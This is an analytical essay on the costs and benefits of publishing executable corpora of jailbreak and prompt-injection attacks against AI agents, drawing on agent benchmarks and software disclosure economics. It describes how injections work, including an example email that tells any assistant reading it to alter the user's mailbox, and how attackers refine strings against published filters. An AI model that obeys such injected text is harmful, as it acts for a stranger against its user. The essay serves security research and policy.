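# Costs and benefits of publishing executable attack corpora against AI agents

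## What an executable attack corpus is and what publishing one means

An executable attack corpus is a library of working attacks on AI systems that anyone who has it can run. It contains the text of each attack and software that replays the attack against a chosen model and reports whether it succeeded. Researchers build these libraries to measure how well AI systems resist manipulation and to compare defences. Many researchers publish their libraries, which attackers can then download as easily as defenders can. People in computer security have argued for decades over the same problem in ordinary software, where anyone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

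Most of the attacks discussed here target AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as an email account, a browser or a code editor. A successful attack can make an agent send a message, move money or delete a file, as well as produce objectionable text.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak prompt as an input crafted to make a model violate its guardrails, meaning the policies, standing instructions and automatic filters that constrain it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read on the user's behalf.

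Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to mark the newsletter below it as read. If the assistant does so, the injection has worked, because a stranger has changed the user's mailbox without having access to it. This does no harm when the second message is a newsletter, but it would if that message were a fraud warning from the user's bank.

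The weakness arises because the user's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). A defender can't simply ban sentences that look like instructions, because some of them are legitimate. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks its reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That sentence is only content to report if the user wanted a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Whether text counts as an attack therefore depends on what the user asked for, which is one reason a useful corpus has to store more than text.

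### The parts of a corpus

The parts are easy to see in AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, because each one is a separate object in the code.

The simulated environment stands in for the place where the agent works. AgentDojo has four such environments: an office workspace, a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains invented data and gives the agent tools to read and change it. Some places in the data, such as the body of an email, are slots for attack text.

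The task consists of the user's legitimate request and the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every request with every goal in the same environment, which gave 629 test cases: 40 × 6 in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking. The suite has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

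The attack string goes into the slot. In AgentDojo, a small function generates the string from the attacker's goal, while other collections store complete strings that people wrote by hand.

The success check inspects the environment after the run. In the example above, it would check whether the mailbox shows the newsletter as read. AgentDojo does this with ordinary code, because an attack that fools the agent might also fool a language model used as a judge. The choice of check affects the result. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of attacks on agents that work through a command line, scored its runs both ways. Averaged over 19 models, the language model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while coded checks counted 15.4%.

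The last component is the script that replays the attack. INFUSE's script starts a fresh, isolated software environment for each run, plants the attack, lets the agent work within a limit on steps and cost, then records and scores what happened. Such limits can distort a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models by the judge's count, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a cost cap that cut its runs short and warn against reading it as robustness. Someone with the script can discover this, which they couldn't do from the published percentage alone.

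Each part is of some use to both sides.

| Part | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Shows whether a defence stops the attack without spoiling the user's legitimate work | Suggests goals that an agent with given tools can carry out |
| Simulated environment | Allows testing without touching real mailboxes or accounts | Provides a practice range where failed attempts alert nobody |
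| Attack string | Supplies known cases for testing and for training filters | May work on a real system as it stands, and offers a pattern to vary |
| Success check | Makes results comparable before and after a change | Gives automatic feedback that a program can use to search for better strings |
| Replay script | Makes it cheap to repeat the whole test after every update | Lets someone with little skill try many attacks on many models |

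A defender needs all five parts to get a trustworthy measurement, but an attacker who wants one success needs only the string.

A copied attack string often fails in different agent software. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in one piece of agent software in two others, keeping the model, task and attack the same, 102 of 456 (22.4%) still worked. But attackers can also use existing strings to generate new ones. In *LLMail-Inject*, a collection of injections against an email assistant, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort successful attacks into 12 families of technique and then write 500 new attacks based on those families. Without any revision of the failed attacks, 90 of the 500 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 worked on GPT-5.2.

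### Lists, descriptions and empty test environments

People often file three other kinds of publication under the same heading, and arguments about the risk of publishing go wrong when they do.

A list of harmful requests contains no attacks. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built *ClearHarm*, a set of 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, by prompting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wanted requests that a model should refuse however they are worded. Older lists include many that become acceptable after a small change. For example, a request for a program that automates hate speech on social media becomes an ordinary programming question if the word "hate" is removed. Including such requests makes jailbreaks that merely rephrase a request look stronger than they are. ClearHarm contains requests for testers to use but no method for getting a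 model to answer them, so an attacker gains almost nothing from it.

The line is harder to draw for a written description of a technique, and has recently become more so. Readers used to need days of programming to run an attack described in a paper. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave that job to a team of AI agents, with one to plan, one to write code and one to audit the result against the paper. The agents turned 30 published jailbreaks into working programs in an average of 28 minutes each, and the programs' success rates differed from the published ones by a mean of 0.26 percentage points. Eight of the attacks had no usable official code, and the success rates of the programs for those attacks ranged from 12 points below the published figures to 2 points above.

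Having the official code still made rebuilt attacks more successful. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice. The versions made from the paper alone succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% for those made with the code as well. The gain ranged from about 5 percentage points for simple methods to almost 49 for the most elaborate one, and came mainly from small implementation details that the papers had left out. The average gain probably overstates the usual one, because the five included the attacks with the largest gains in the main experiment. The models that rebuilt the attacks are also about a year old, and stronger ones should need less help. However, these attacks were all jailbreaks. An attack on an agent also depends on the tools and data around the model, and rebuilding those from a description may well take longer.

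Finally, a test environment can be published without attack strings. AgentDojo comes with a few general-purpose attacks but is designed for researchers to add their own, and someone could publish only the environments, tasks and checks. Defenders who can write their own attacks would lose little. Attackers would not get a working attack, but they could still test their own in the environment and get automatic feedback.

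### How large the collections are

LLMail-Inject is the standard example of a large corpus. It came from a public contest that its organisers, most of them at Microsoft, ran in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. Each of the 839 participants played an outsider who could send one email to a simulated user. An attack succeeded if the email reached the user's AI assistant, got past the defences and made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. The contest drew 461,640 attempts, which contained 208,095 unique attack samples.

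Most of those samples do not work. About 29,000 got the assistant to use its email tool, and about 3,000 of these, roughly 1.4% of all samples, also escaped detection. Defenders can still train a filter on the failures or study them to see what people try. An attacker would look for the 3,000 successes, which are easy to find because the released records list the stages each attempt passed.

Hong and colleagues collected even more text in JailbreakDB, which holds 445,752 unique jailbreaks from 14 sources, each pairing standing instructions with a user's message. It has no simulated environment, but jailbreaks need less of one than injections do. A model to attack and some way of judging its answer are usually enough. *JailbreakBench* (2024) is closer to being executable. For each attack it stores the prompt, the model's response, a verdict on that response and details such as the number of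 queries the attack took, and a single command loads them all. INFUSE is small by comparison, with 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios, but it has every part in the table above.

A large corpus also isn't necessarily varied. Chang and colleagues sorted nine collections by properties such as whether the user could see the injected text and whether the attack tried to alter the agent's memory. They classify LLMail-Inject, which has 208,095 samples, by just four attack scenarios. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that it is diverse because hundreds of people wrote it, and report that one clustering method could not place 92,615 of the samples in any group. The two views are compatible because the wording varies enormously, while the goal is almost always to make an assistant send an email. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this narrowness. Training a filter on such a corpus may expose it to many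 phrasings of only a few attacks.

### Terms from software security

Much of the evidence on publishing attacks concerns ordinary software and has its own vocabulary. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that someone can exploit. Exploit code is a program that demonstrates or carries out an attack on a flaw, and a harmless demonstration is called a proof of concept. Exploitation in the wild means real attacks that the systems' owners did not authorise. A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw. Flaws in AI products can receive CVE numbers too. For example, Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for an email-based prompt injection against its Copilot assistant.

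A patch is the vendor's fix for a flaw, and remediation happens when users install it. Until then, an attacker can keep exploiting the flaw on their machines. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) notes that companies running their software as an online service can often fix it quickly for most customers, while other software stays vulnerable until each deployer installs the update.

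Full disclosure means publishing a flaw immediately, whether or not a fix exists. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first, and the two agree on a date and publish together. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls coordinated disclosure the best balance of interests, but says it can turn into full disclosure if the parties cannot agree on a date.

Coordinated disclosure is an awkward fit for an executable attack corpus because it typically withholds the proof of concept to slow attackers down, and a corpus consists almost entirely of proofs of concept. It may also be unclear whom to notify. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness shared by every classifier trained with gradient descent, the standard method of machine learning, and could not name a vendor able to fix it. An attack string that works on several developers' models, inside agents that many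 deployers run, raises a similar problem.

### The question

The effect of publishing a corpus depends on what it gives attackers and defenders beyond what they would have had anyway. Knowing that the corpus contains working attacks, or that defenders run it, is not enough to conclude that publishing it is dangerous or useful.

Without a published corpus, attackers can still work from papers, and Jailbreak Foundry shows how easy it has become to turn a paper into a program. They can also search for attacks themselves. In the first round of LLMail-Inject, teams that eventually beat a text-based filter had made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and those that beat a language model acting as judge had made 506, with enormous variation between teams. A published string spares an attacker that search, but this saves little work unless attacks are hard to find. They were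 hard to find in a scenario where teams had to trick the assistant into sending out a profit forecast from another email. With all the defences combined to protect GPT-4o-mini, only about one in six teams that tried ever succeeded. Long delays before disclosure also do not necessarily reduce risk, since malicious actors may find the same flaw independently, according to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners.

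Publication helps defenders only as far as someone can act on it, and defenders differ in what they already have. A large developer with staff who attack its models all year may already have most of what a corpus contains. A small company that runs an agent on someone else's model may have none of it, and may also be unable to change the model once it learns of a weakness.

Whether publishing a corpus does more good than harm also depends on the alternative. Compared with withholding the corpus, publishing it informs every defender and every attacker. Compared with sharing it privately with the developers whose models it breaks, publishing still informs every attacker, but the only defenders it adds are those the developers' private access would have left out, such as independent researchers and small deployers. Publishing can therefore be better than withholding a corpus but worse than sharing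 it privately. The question is whether publication causes more successful attacks than it prevents, counting only prevented attacks that no more limited form of sharing would have stopped.

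## What theory says about when publishing an attack helps defenders

Economists who study software flaws have modelled three decisions that affect what happens when someone publishes an attack: whether a flaw is worth attacking, how soon the vendor fixes it, and when the finder should disclose it publicly. Publication increases successful attacks in some ways and reduces them in others, so the models can't show whether it helps defenders overall without data. They do show which quantities matter, and most of the public disagreement over exploit code and prompt libraries is about the values of a few of them.

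### The attacker's decision

In 2006 the economists Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang published a model of a profit-seeking attacker who picks targets at random. A share n of users run software with a particular flaw, and a share θ of them have installed the fix. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability n(1 − θ), and each success is worth ρ to the attacker.

The attacker pays a fixed cost, C0, to write or obtain exploit code, and then a further cost, c, for every attempt. Nobody can make more than κ attempts. The profit from k attempts is

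k(ρn(1 − θ) − c) − C0

The bracket is the average gain from one attempt, and it is the same for the first attempt as for the last. An attacker who gains from one attempt therefore gains from all of them, and makes either κ attempts or none. Attacking pays when

C0 < κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c)

The fixed cost differs between people. A skilled programmer can write exploit code cheaply, while a "script kiddie", who can only run other people's code, may have no affordable way to get it until someone publishes it. Let N be the number of potential attackers, m the share of them who know about the flaw, and F the share of those whose fixed cost is low enough to make attacking pay. Then

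total attacks = N × m × κ × F

Multiplying that by n(1 − θ) gives the number of successful attacks.

Publication raises m, and if it includes working code, it also lowers C0, which raises F. But it may also prompt users to protect themselves, which raises θ. Even a patch can help attackers, because it protects only those who install it and shows everyone else where the flaw was. The three economists concluded that they could not tell from theory which effect is larger, and turned to records of attacks on decoy computers.

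The same quantities have rough counterparts for AI agents.

| Symbol | Ordinary software | Attacks on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| m | Share of attackers who know of the flaw | Share who know of the attack |
| C0 | Cost of getting working exploit code | Cost of finding or obtaining a working attack string |
| c | Cost of one attempt | Cost of sending one email or planting one web page |
| κ | Most attempts one attacker can make | The same, often limited by account bans and rate limits |
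| ρ | Value of a success | Value of what the agent can do, such as moving money |
| n | Share of users with the flaw | Share of agents on which the string works if nothing stops it |
| θ | Share of those users who have installed the fix | Share of attempts on those agents that defences stop |

A good patch stops an exploit every time, whereas a defence against prompt injection usually stops only some attempts, a difference the last row does not show. An attacker can also reword a blocked string, so θ may fall again after a defender has raised it.

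### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers, each able to make 100 attempts. An attempt costs $2 and a success is worth $50. The flaw affects 40% of users, and half of them have protected themselves, so one attempt in five succeeds. An average attempt therefore brings in $10 and costs $2, so 100 attempts earn $800, and anyone who can get exploit code for less than that will attack.

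At first only 10% of the attackers, or 100 people, know about the flaw. Their fixed costs are spread evenly between $0 and $4,000, so 20 of them can get the code for under $800. Those 20 make 2,000 attempts, and 400 succeed.

Then someone publishes working exploit code. Half of the potential attackers, 500 people, now know about the flaw, and the code lowers their fixed costs to between $0 and $1,000. Attacking is profitable for four-fifths of them. These 400 attackers make 40,000 attempts, and 8,000 succeed. Successful attacks rise twentyfold because five times as many people know about the flaw and attacking is profitable for four times as large a share of them.

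| Situation | Aware (m) | Range of C0 | Protected (θ) | Attackers who act | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people know | 10% | $0–4,000 | 50% | 20 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Description published | 50% | $0–4,000 | 50% | 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Working code published | 50% | $0–1,000 | 50% | 400 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Working code published, users respond | 50% | $0–1,000 | 84% | about 62 | about 6,200 | about 400 |

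Protection has to rise from 50% to about 84% to bring the number of successful attacks back down to 400. It would have to reach 97.5% if attackers kept making 40,000 attempts, but many give up because protection also makes attacking less profitable. At 90%, an average attempt earns only what it costs, and the attacks stop altogether. If only a description of the attack were published, without code, 74% protection would be enough to bring successes back to 400.

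In the last row, attackers make three times as many attempts as before publication, but the total number of successes does not change. A study that counts attempts rather than victims can therefore report that publication did harm. The result also depends on what attackers had before publication. If half of them had already known about the flaw and had easy access to code for exploiting it, they would have succeeded 8,000 times before anyone published, and any protection that publication prompted would have been a clear gain.

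Users may take months to raise the share of patched installations from 50% to 84%. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the race between patches and exploits, using earlier measurements in which half of installations were patched after about 100 days. At that pace the rise would take more than five months, during which attackers could use the published code. They found that automating the writing of exploits would help attackers more than automating the writing of patches would help defenders, partly because 78% of patches in their data already existed when the flaw became public, so writing the rest faster would change little. Getting patches installed faster could matter more than either kind of automation. An AI developer that hosts its own model largely avoids the installation delay, but it still has to find a change that works.

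### The vendor's decision and the best deadline

The attacker model takes the fix as given. In a 2010 model by Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, the vendor chooses when to release it. Patching earlier costs the vendor more, because it has to move programmers from other work or pay for overtime. Patching later leaves customers exposed for longer, and the vendor bears some of their losses through lost sales, complaints and damage to its reputation. The vendor picks the date that minimises the sum of the patch cost and its share of the losses.

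Disclosure raises customers' losses for each day without a patch, so a vendor that bears part of those losses gains more by patching sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers lose $1,000 a day while few attackers know of a flaw and $10,000 a day after disclosure, and that the vendor bears a fifth of these losses. Patching a day sooner saves the vendor $200 before disclosure and $2,000 after it. If the extra work costs $500 for each day gained, the vendor will hurry only after disclosure. A vendor that bore none of its customers' losses would not hurry in either case.

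This pressure works by exposing customers to harm, but a deadline can reduce the damage by giving the vendor a reason to hurry before anything becomes public. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) found that the total cost to society is lowest when the vendor gets some time before disclosure, but less than it would choose for itself. A vendor that bears only part of the losses will take too long if left alone.

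The argument holds only if the vendor can produce a fix with enough effort. If AI developers don't know how to remove a weakness, a deadline can at most push them to adopt partial measures such as filters, or to limit what an agent may do. The argument also depends on the vendor sharing in the losses. When an injected email makes a small company's assistant leak a file, the company and its customers suffer first, and the developer of the underlying model may hardly notice. Publicity about a named model could change that, but a benchmark score that compares models may put as much pressure on the developer as publishing the attack strings.

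### What secrecy can protect

The legal scholar Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) argues that the computer security slogan "no security through obscurity" and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" are each right under different conditions. It sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. When disclosure helps mainly defenders, openness is best, as advocates of open source software believe. When it helps mainly attackers, as with military plans, secrecy is best. Swire uses the term "public domain" for cases where disclosure helps neither side much, and "information sharing" for cases where it helps both a lot. A corpus of working attacks fits best in this last group. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review on the security blog Shostack + Friends, calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks its factors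 as high or low without assigning numbers.

Swire also explained why secrecy often fails in computing. A hidden trap works well against the first soldiers to reach it, but much less well once attackers can return repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Hackers can probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption many times with little effort, so they soon learn whatever the defender was hiding. Critics on a security mailing list went further and told Swire that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this is not always possible when the software runs on someone else's system (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Security & Obscurity*).

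Many AI agents run on systems that attackers don't control. An outsider attacking a bank's assistant, for example, may get few attempts before the bank notices, and may never see how the assistant responded. Attackers can partly overcome these limits by rehearsing in a corpus's simulated environment, but how much they learn depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real agent. Publishing a copy of a particular company's set-up would therefore reveal much more than publishing an invented office with invented emails.

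The choice between secrecy and openness also depends on who the defenders are. An army knows who its soldiers are, so it can warn them without telling the enemy and order them to change their defences. Swire concluded that disclosure does more good when there are many independent users and nobody can warn only the friendly ones or order them to act. AI agents fall between these two cases. A researcher can privately contact the handful of developers that train most of the leading models, but nobody has a list of all the companies that have built agents on those models. If the developer can stop an attack by changing the model, private reporting can provide most of the benefit of publication. If the companies running the agents have to stop it, for instance by removing a tool or requiring human approval for payments, reporting it privately to the developer leaves out many of the people who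 need to act.

### Whether someone else would have found the attack

In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla put the case against disclosure in its most exact form. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher discloses it and a patch comes out the same day, attackers will still break into systems whose owners are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher stays silent and no one else ever finds the flaw, the cost is zero. If a criminal finds it, there is first a period in which a small group exploits it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, and then it becomes public anyway. With p_r as the probability that a criminal finds it, disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

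p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, disclosure is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 80%. If the two do equal damage, the threshold is 50%. Rescorla thought secret exploitation would usually do less damage, because fewer people take part and because heavy use of a flaw tends to reveal it.

Rescorla estimated the chance of rediscovery by assuming that people find flaws in random order. If they were using up a program's supply of flaws, the rate of new discoveries should fall as the program ages. In a public database, Rescorla found no statistically reliable fall for the four programs studied most closely, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. That would be consistent with an enormous supply of flaws and a tiny chance that two people find the same one. Even a fit to the whole dataset, which Rescorla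 considered biased in favour of disclosure, implies only about a 22% chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year.

The same fit implies that someone will eventually find every flaw, which seems to favor disclosure, but Rescorla argued that a later loss is still better than an earlier one. He discounted future losses at between 3% and 12% a year. At the 3% rate, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by a criminal causes losses at least 12% greater than discovery by a researcher. At the 12% rate, the losses must be about 52% greater.

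The argument's weak point is its assumption that flaws are found in random order. When Rescorla defended the argument on a cryptography mailing list, one member replied that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla conceded that the question was open and needed more study. Ozment (2005) then used evidence that people rediscover the same flaws to argue that hunting for them is socially useful and that disclosure policies can reasonably pressure vendors, but warned that the results were not conclusive.

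For attacks on AI agents, whether publishing helps defenders depends on what counts as the same attack. Two people are unlikely to write the same attack string word for word, but a criminal needs only a string that has the same effect. The successful strings in LLMail-Inject fell into a few families, so withholding one string from a well-known family probably protects very little. Withholding a new technique may protect a good deal until someone else thinks of it.

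Rescorla's argument covers routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw. Rescorla made an exception for research into new kinds, accepting that it might well be worthwhile because it can lead to new defences. A new technique is therefore the most valuable thing for defenders to learn about and to keep from attackers, while another variation on an old one matters less to either side.

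Rescorla also noted that automatic patching lowers C_pub, which makes disclosure more attractive, and that a vendor that can fix a flaw without announcing it may get the benefit of the discovery without incurring C_pub. Private fixing is generally impossible for open source software, whose changes anyone can read, and uncertain for other programs, because attackers may compare the old and new versions. A developer that hosts its own AI model can change it without giving outsiders either version to inspect. Private reporting is therefore a stronger alternative to publication for hosted models than it was for the desktop software that Rescorla studied, provided the developer makes the fix.

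### Why AI might differ from software

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and fake reviews. Both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that those arguments might not apply to AI, and listed the changes publication must bring about to do harm or good.

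How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Scientific insight helps experts who were close to the discovery, while code helps people with less skill, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Exploit code that anyone can run extends the zone to unskilled attackers.

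AI tools have since changed which attackers gain from a published attack. When AI agents can do the programming, as in Jailbreak Foundry, a written description becomes useful to people who could not have used it before. The same tools help people find attacks on their own, so some no longer need the paper. Publication may therefore help more unskilled attackers than it used to, and add less to what moderately skilled attackers can already do.

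Publishing an attack helps defenders only if it tells them something new, a solution exists, and they can distribute that solution at a reasonable cost. Software usually meets these conditions, because a patch is often easy to write, removes the flaw completely and can be installed automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted software flaws with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

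They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Much of their reasoning concerns AI used against people. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising colleagues by voice. This part of their reasoning applies only weakly to a corpus of attacks on AI agents, because the target is software that a developer can change centrally.

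Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" applies much more directly to prompt injection, which exploits a weakness of that kind. A fix may therefore be easy to distribute but very hard to devise. They also observed that defensive knowledge can help attackers. Grover's developers, for example, found that when they discarded the fake news articles their detector caught, the model's remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker can use a published prompt injection filter in the same way, by running candidate strings through it and keeping the ones that pass. Publishing a corpus with working defences therefore also gives attackers a way to test their strings.

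Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish risky work ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common defence that someone else would soon publish the same thing. So many attack collections are already public that almost any new one adds little danger, and a researcher who considers only that addition will nearly always publish. If every researcher reasons this way, the total added danger can still be large.

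### The public argument, premise by premise

*The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* (SC Media, 2026) is by Douglas McKee of Rapid7, the security company that maintains Metasploit, a public library of exploit code. His central premise is that sophisticated attackers will write their own exploits for any flaw that is worth the trouble. In the attacker model, their C0 is already low enough that publication adds few of them to F. He then argues that security teams cannot test whether their defences detect an attack if they do not know how it works, so secrecy keeps θ down. He thinks AI strengthens this point because security vendors can feed published code to a model and get detection rules within seconds.

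McKee admits that unskilled attackers can run code they do not understand, and that this makes real attacks more likely. He opens with an example from December 2025, when attackers used public code for React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web technology, and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours. He answers that skilled attackers with exclusive knowledge are far more dangerous. This is a claim about ρ, which the simple model treats as equal for everyone. If a skilled intruder does a thousand times as much damage as an unskilled one, it could be worth accepting many more unskilled attacks to stop a few skilled ones. McKee does not estimate either number. Even when detection rules are written in seconds, they protect no one until defenders install them, which Lohn and Jackson's model suggests is the slow part.

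The same dispute arose over AI in November 2025, when Disesdi Susanna Cox published a newsletter post called *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping information from an adversary. Cox objected to red teams posting their libraries of attack strings online. Miessler (2025) quoted the post at length and responded to it in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*.

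Cox's main premise is that nobody can patch these attacks. Blocking one prompt, or even 50,000, leaves a nearly infinite number of variations, so θ hardly rises when a library becomes public. Cox adds that a published string remains useful after defenders block it, because an attacker can keep altering it until some version gets through. Publication therefore lowers C0 permanently. If both premises hold, disclosure helps attackers without helping defenders, and Cox concludes that disclosing successful attacks "does nothing to make anyone safer".

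Miessler, a security professional who also tests AI systems, disputes both premises, arguing that an imperfect defence is worth having if it cuts the risk by 50–90%. Attackers also don't need the libraries, in Miessler's view, because serious ones have long known how to combine and vary attack strings automatically, and AI keeps making this easier. In the model's terms, θ can rise usefully, while m and C0 are already close to where publication would put them. Miessler also says that careful testers never publish the exact strings that worked against a client. This keeps n low for what they do publish, because a general string is less likely to work on any particular company's agent.

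In the invented example, the outcome depends heavily on where in Miessler's range the truth lies. Suppose publication has its full effect on attackers, and defenders then stop half of the attempts that would have succeeded. Successes settle at 1,500, well above the 400 before publication. If defenders stop 90%, attacking is no longer worthwhile and successes fall to zero. The break-even point is about 68%. Miessler would reply that attackers gain much less from publication than the example assumes, which would lower the break-even point. He bases this mostly on professional experience, but also on his own AI system's search of the arguments, whose results he calls mixed but favourable to sharing.

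Cox's point about variation applies most strongly to an attacker who cares about one target. In the attacker model, the attacker spreads attempts over random victims, so a defence that cuts the success rate from 20% to 2% makes the attacks unprofitable. Someone who wants access to one particular mailbox can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a defender who notices the first dozen can block the sender. Even so, a published library could help ordinary users against mass attacks but do little for a company targeted by a determined attacker.

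Miessler frames the disagreement as whether an attack string is more like a zero-day or a Metasploit module. A zero-day is an exploit for a flaw that has no patch yet, and the security community agrees that nobody should publish one immediately, whereas publishing Metasploit modules is normal practice. Neither comparison fits well. Researchers delay publishing a zero-day because a patch is coming, but there may never be a complete patch for prompt injection. Without one, the usual reason for a short delay doesn't apply, but permanent secrecy isn't necessarily better, because defenders would have to build partial defences against attacks they had never seen.

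AI may also be changing how published techniques reach attackers. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* is by a writer who has generally favoured sharing attack techniques among professionals, provided they consider their audience, but who now doubts that the old balance will last, because any public post or code repository can become training data for AI models. An attacker could then use a technique by asking a model for help, without having heard of the library it came from. Defenders can also ask a model, but they have to do so before the attack.

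## What happened to attacks on software after disclosure and exploit release

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang counted attacks on 14 decoy computers to get data on what their model left open. Later researchers used alerts from hundreds of companies and download records from millions of PCs. Attacks generally come sooner once a flaw or its exploit code is public, and they usually reach more machines. It is harder to show how much of this is due to publication, because people don't release exploit code at random and most of the studies could count attempted attacks but not successful break-ins.

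### Decoy machines

A honeypot is a computer that researchers put online to attract attacks. It has no legitimate users, so its traffic is easy to sort. The three economists used nine weeks of traffic, recorded between November 2002 and December 2003, from 14 honeypots running Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD or Windows. They drew 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the traffic for signatures, which are patterns that indicate an attempt to exploit a particular flaw. They found attempts to exploit only 44 of the 328.

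The simplest estimate compares the rise in attacks on a flaw after its publication with the rise over the same period for flaws that stayed secret. By this estimate, publication added 0.74 attacks a day. The economists trust a regression with fixed effects more. It compares each flaw only with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between flaws, such as how many people use the software. In this regression, publication added about 0.11 attacks per host per day, or one extra attack every nine days. The average includes many flaws that nobody attacked, so the increase for an attacked flaw would be larger.

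The results for patches are less stable. In the fixed-effects regression, releasing a patch for an already public flaw added another 0.17 attacks a day, but in the simple comparison it removed 0.48. When the economists also allowed for the time since publication and since the patch, public flaws without a patch drew more attacks than patched ones. The size of the estimated effects also varies widely. In one simulated case, publication raises attacks from about 5 a day to 5.2, while in another a patch cuts them by about 31 a day. Forty-four attacked flaws are too few to settle these questions. In all the estimates, however, public flaws without a patch attract more attacks than secret ones.

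In the honeypot data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time. The economists concluded that patches give attackers information that helps them write exploits faster. But vendors may have been quicker to patch flaws that were easy to exploit, which would produce the same pattern. If the economists are right, withholding exploit code protects less than it seems to, because attackers can still learn from the patch.

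Honeypots attract mainly crude, untargeted attacks, and the economists could not observe losses or tell whether an attack would have succeeded on a real, defended machine. Their main estimates also compare secret, published and patched flaws, so they do not separate the effect of exploit code from that of announcing the flaw.

### Full and limited disclosure at 960 firms

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch a network for known patterns of attack. They compared flaws whose finders told everyone at once with flaws whose finders first told only the vendor or security companies.

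After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, attacks spread faster, and they reached more of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), an earlier analysis of the same number of firms, found a slight fall in the total.

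In the LSE Business Review, the two researchers argued that attackers abandon a flaw when attacks on it stop working, so the earlier end of attacks suggests that full disclosure also makes defenders act sooner. They did not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

The same number of attacks can do more harm if more of them come early, when fewer machines are protected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts under either policy. Under limited disclosure, 200 come early, when 20% of targets are protected, and 800 come late, when 80% are. That gives 320 successes. If full disclosure moves 400 of the late attempts into the early period and changes nothing else, successes rise to 560. But if it also prompts faster protection, so that 50% of targets are protected early and 90% late, successes fall to 340. Mitra and Ransbotham's data come from alerts, which record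 attempts rather than successes, so they cannot be used to tell which of these outcomes is closer to the truth.

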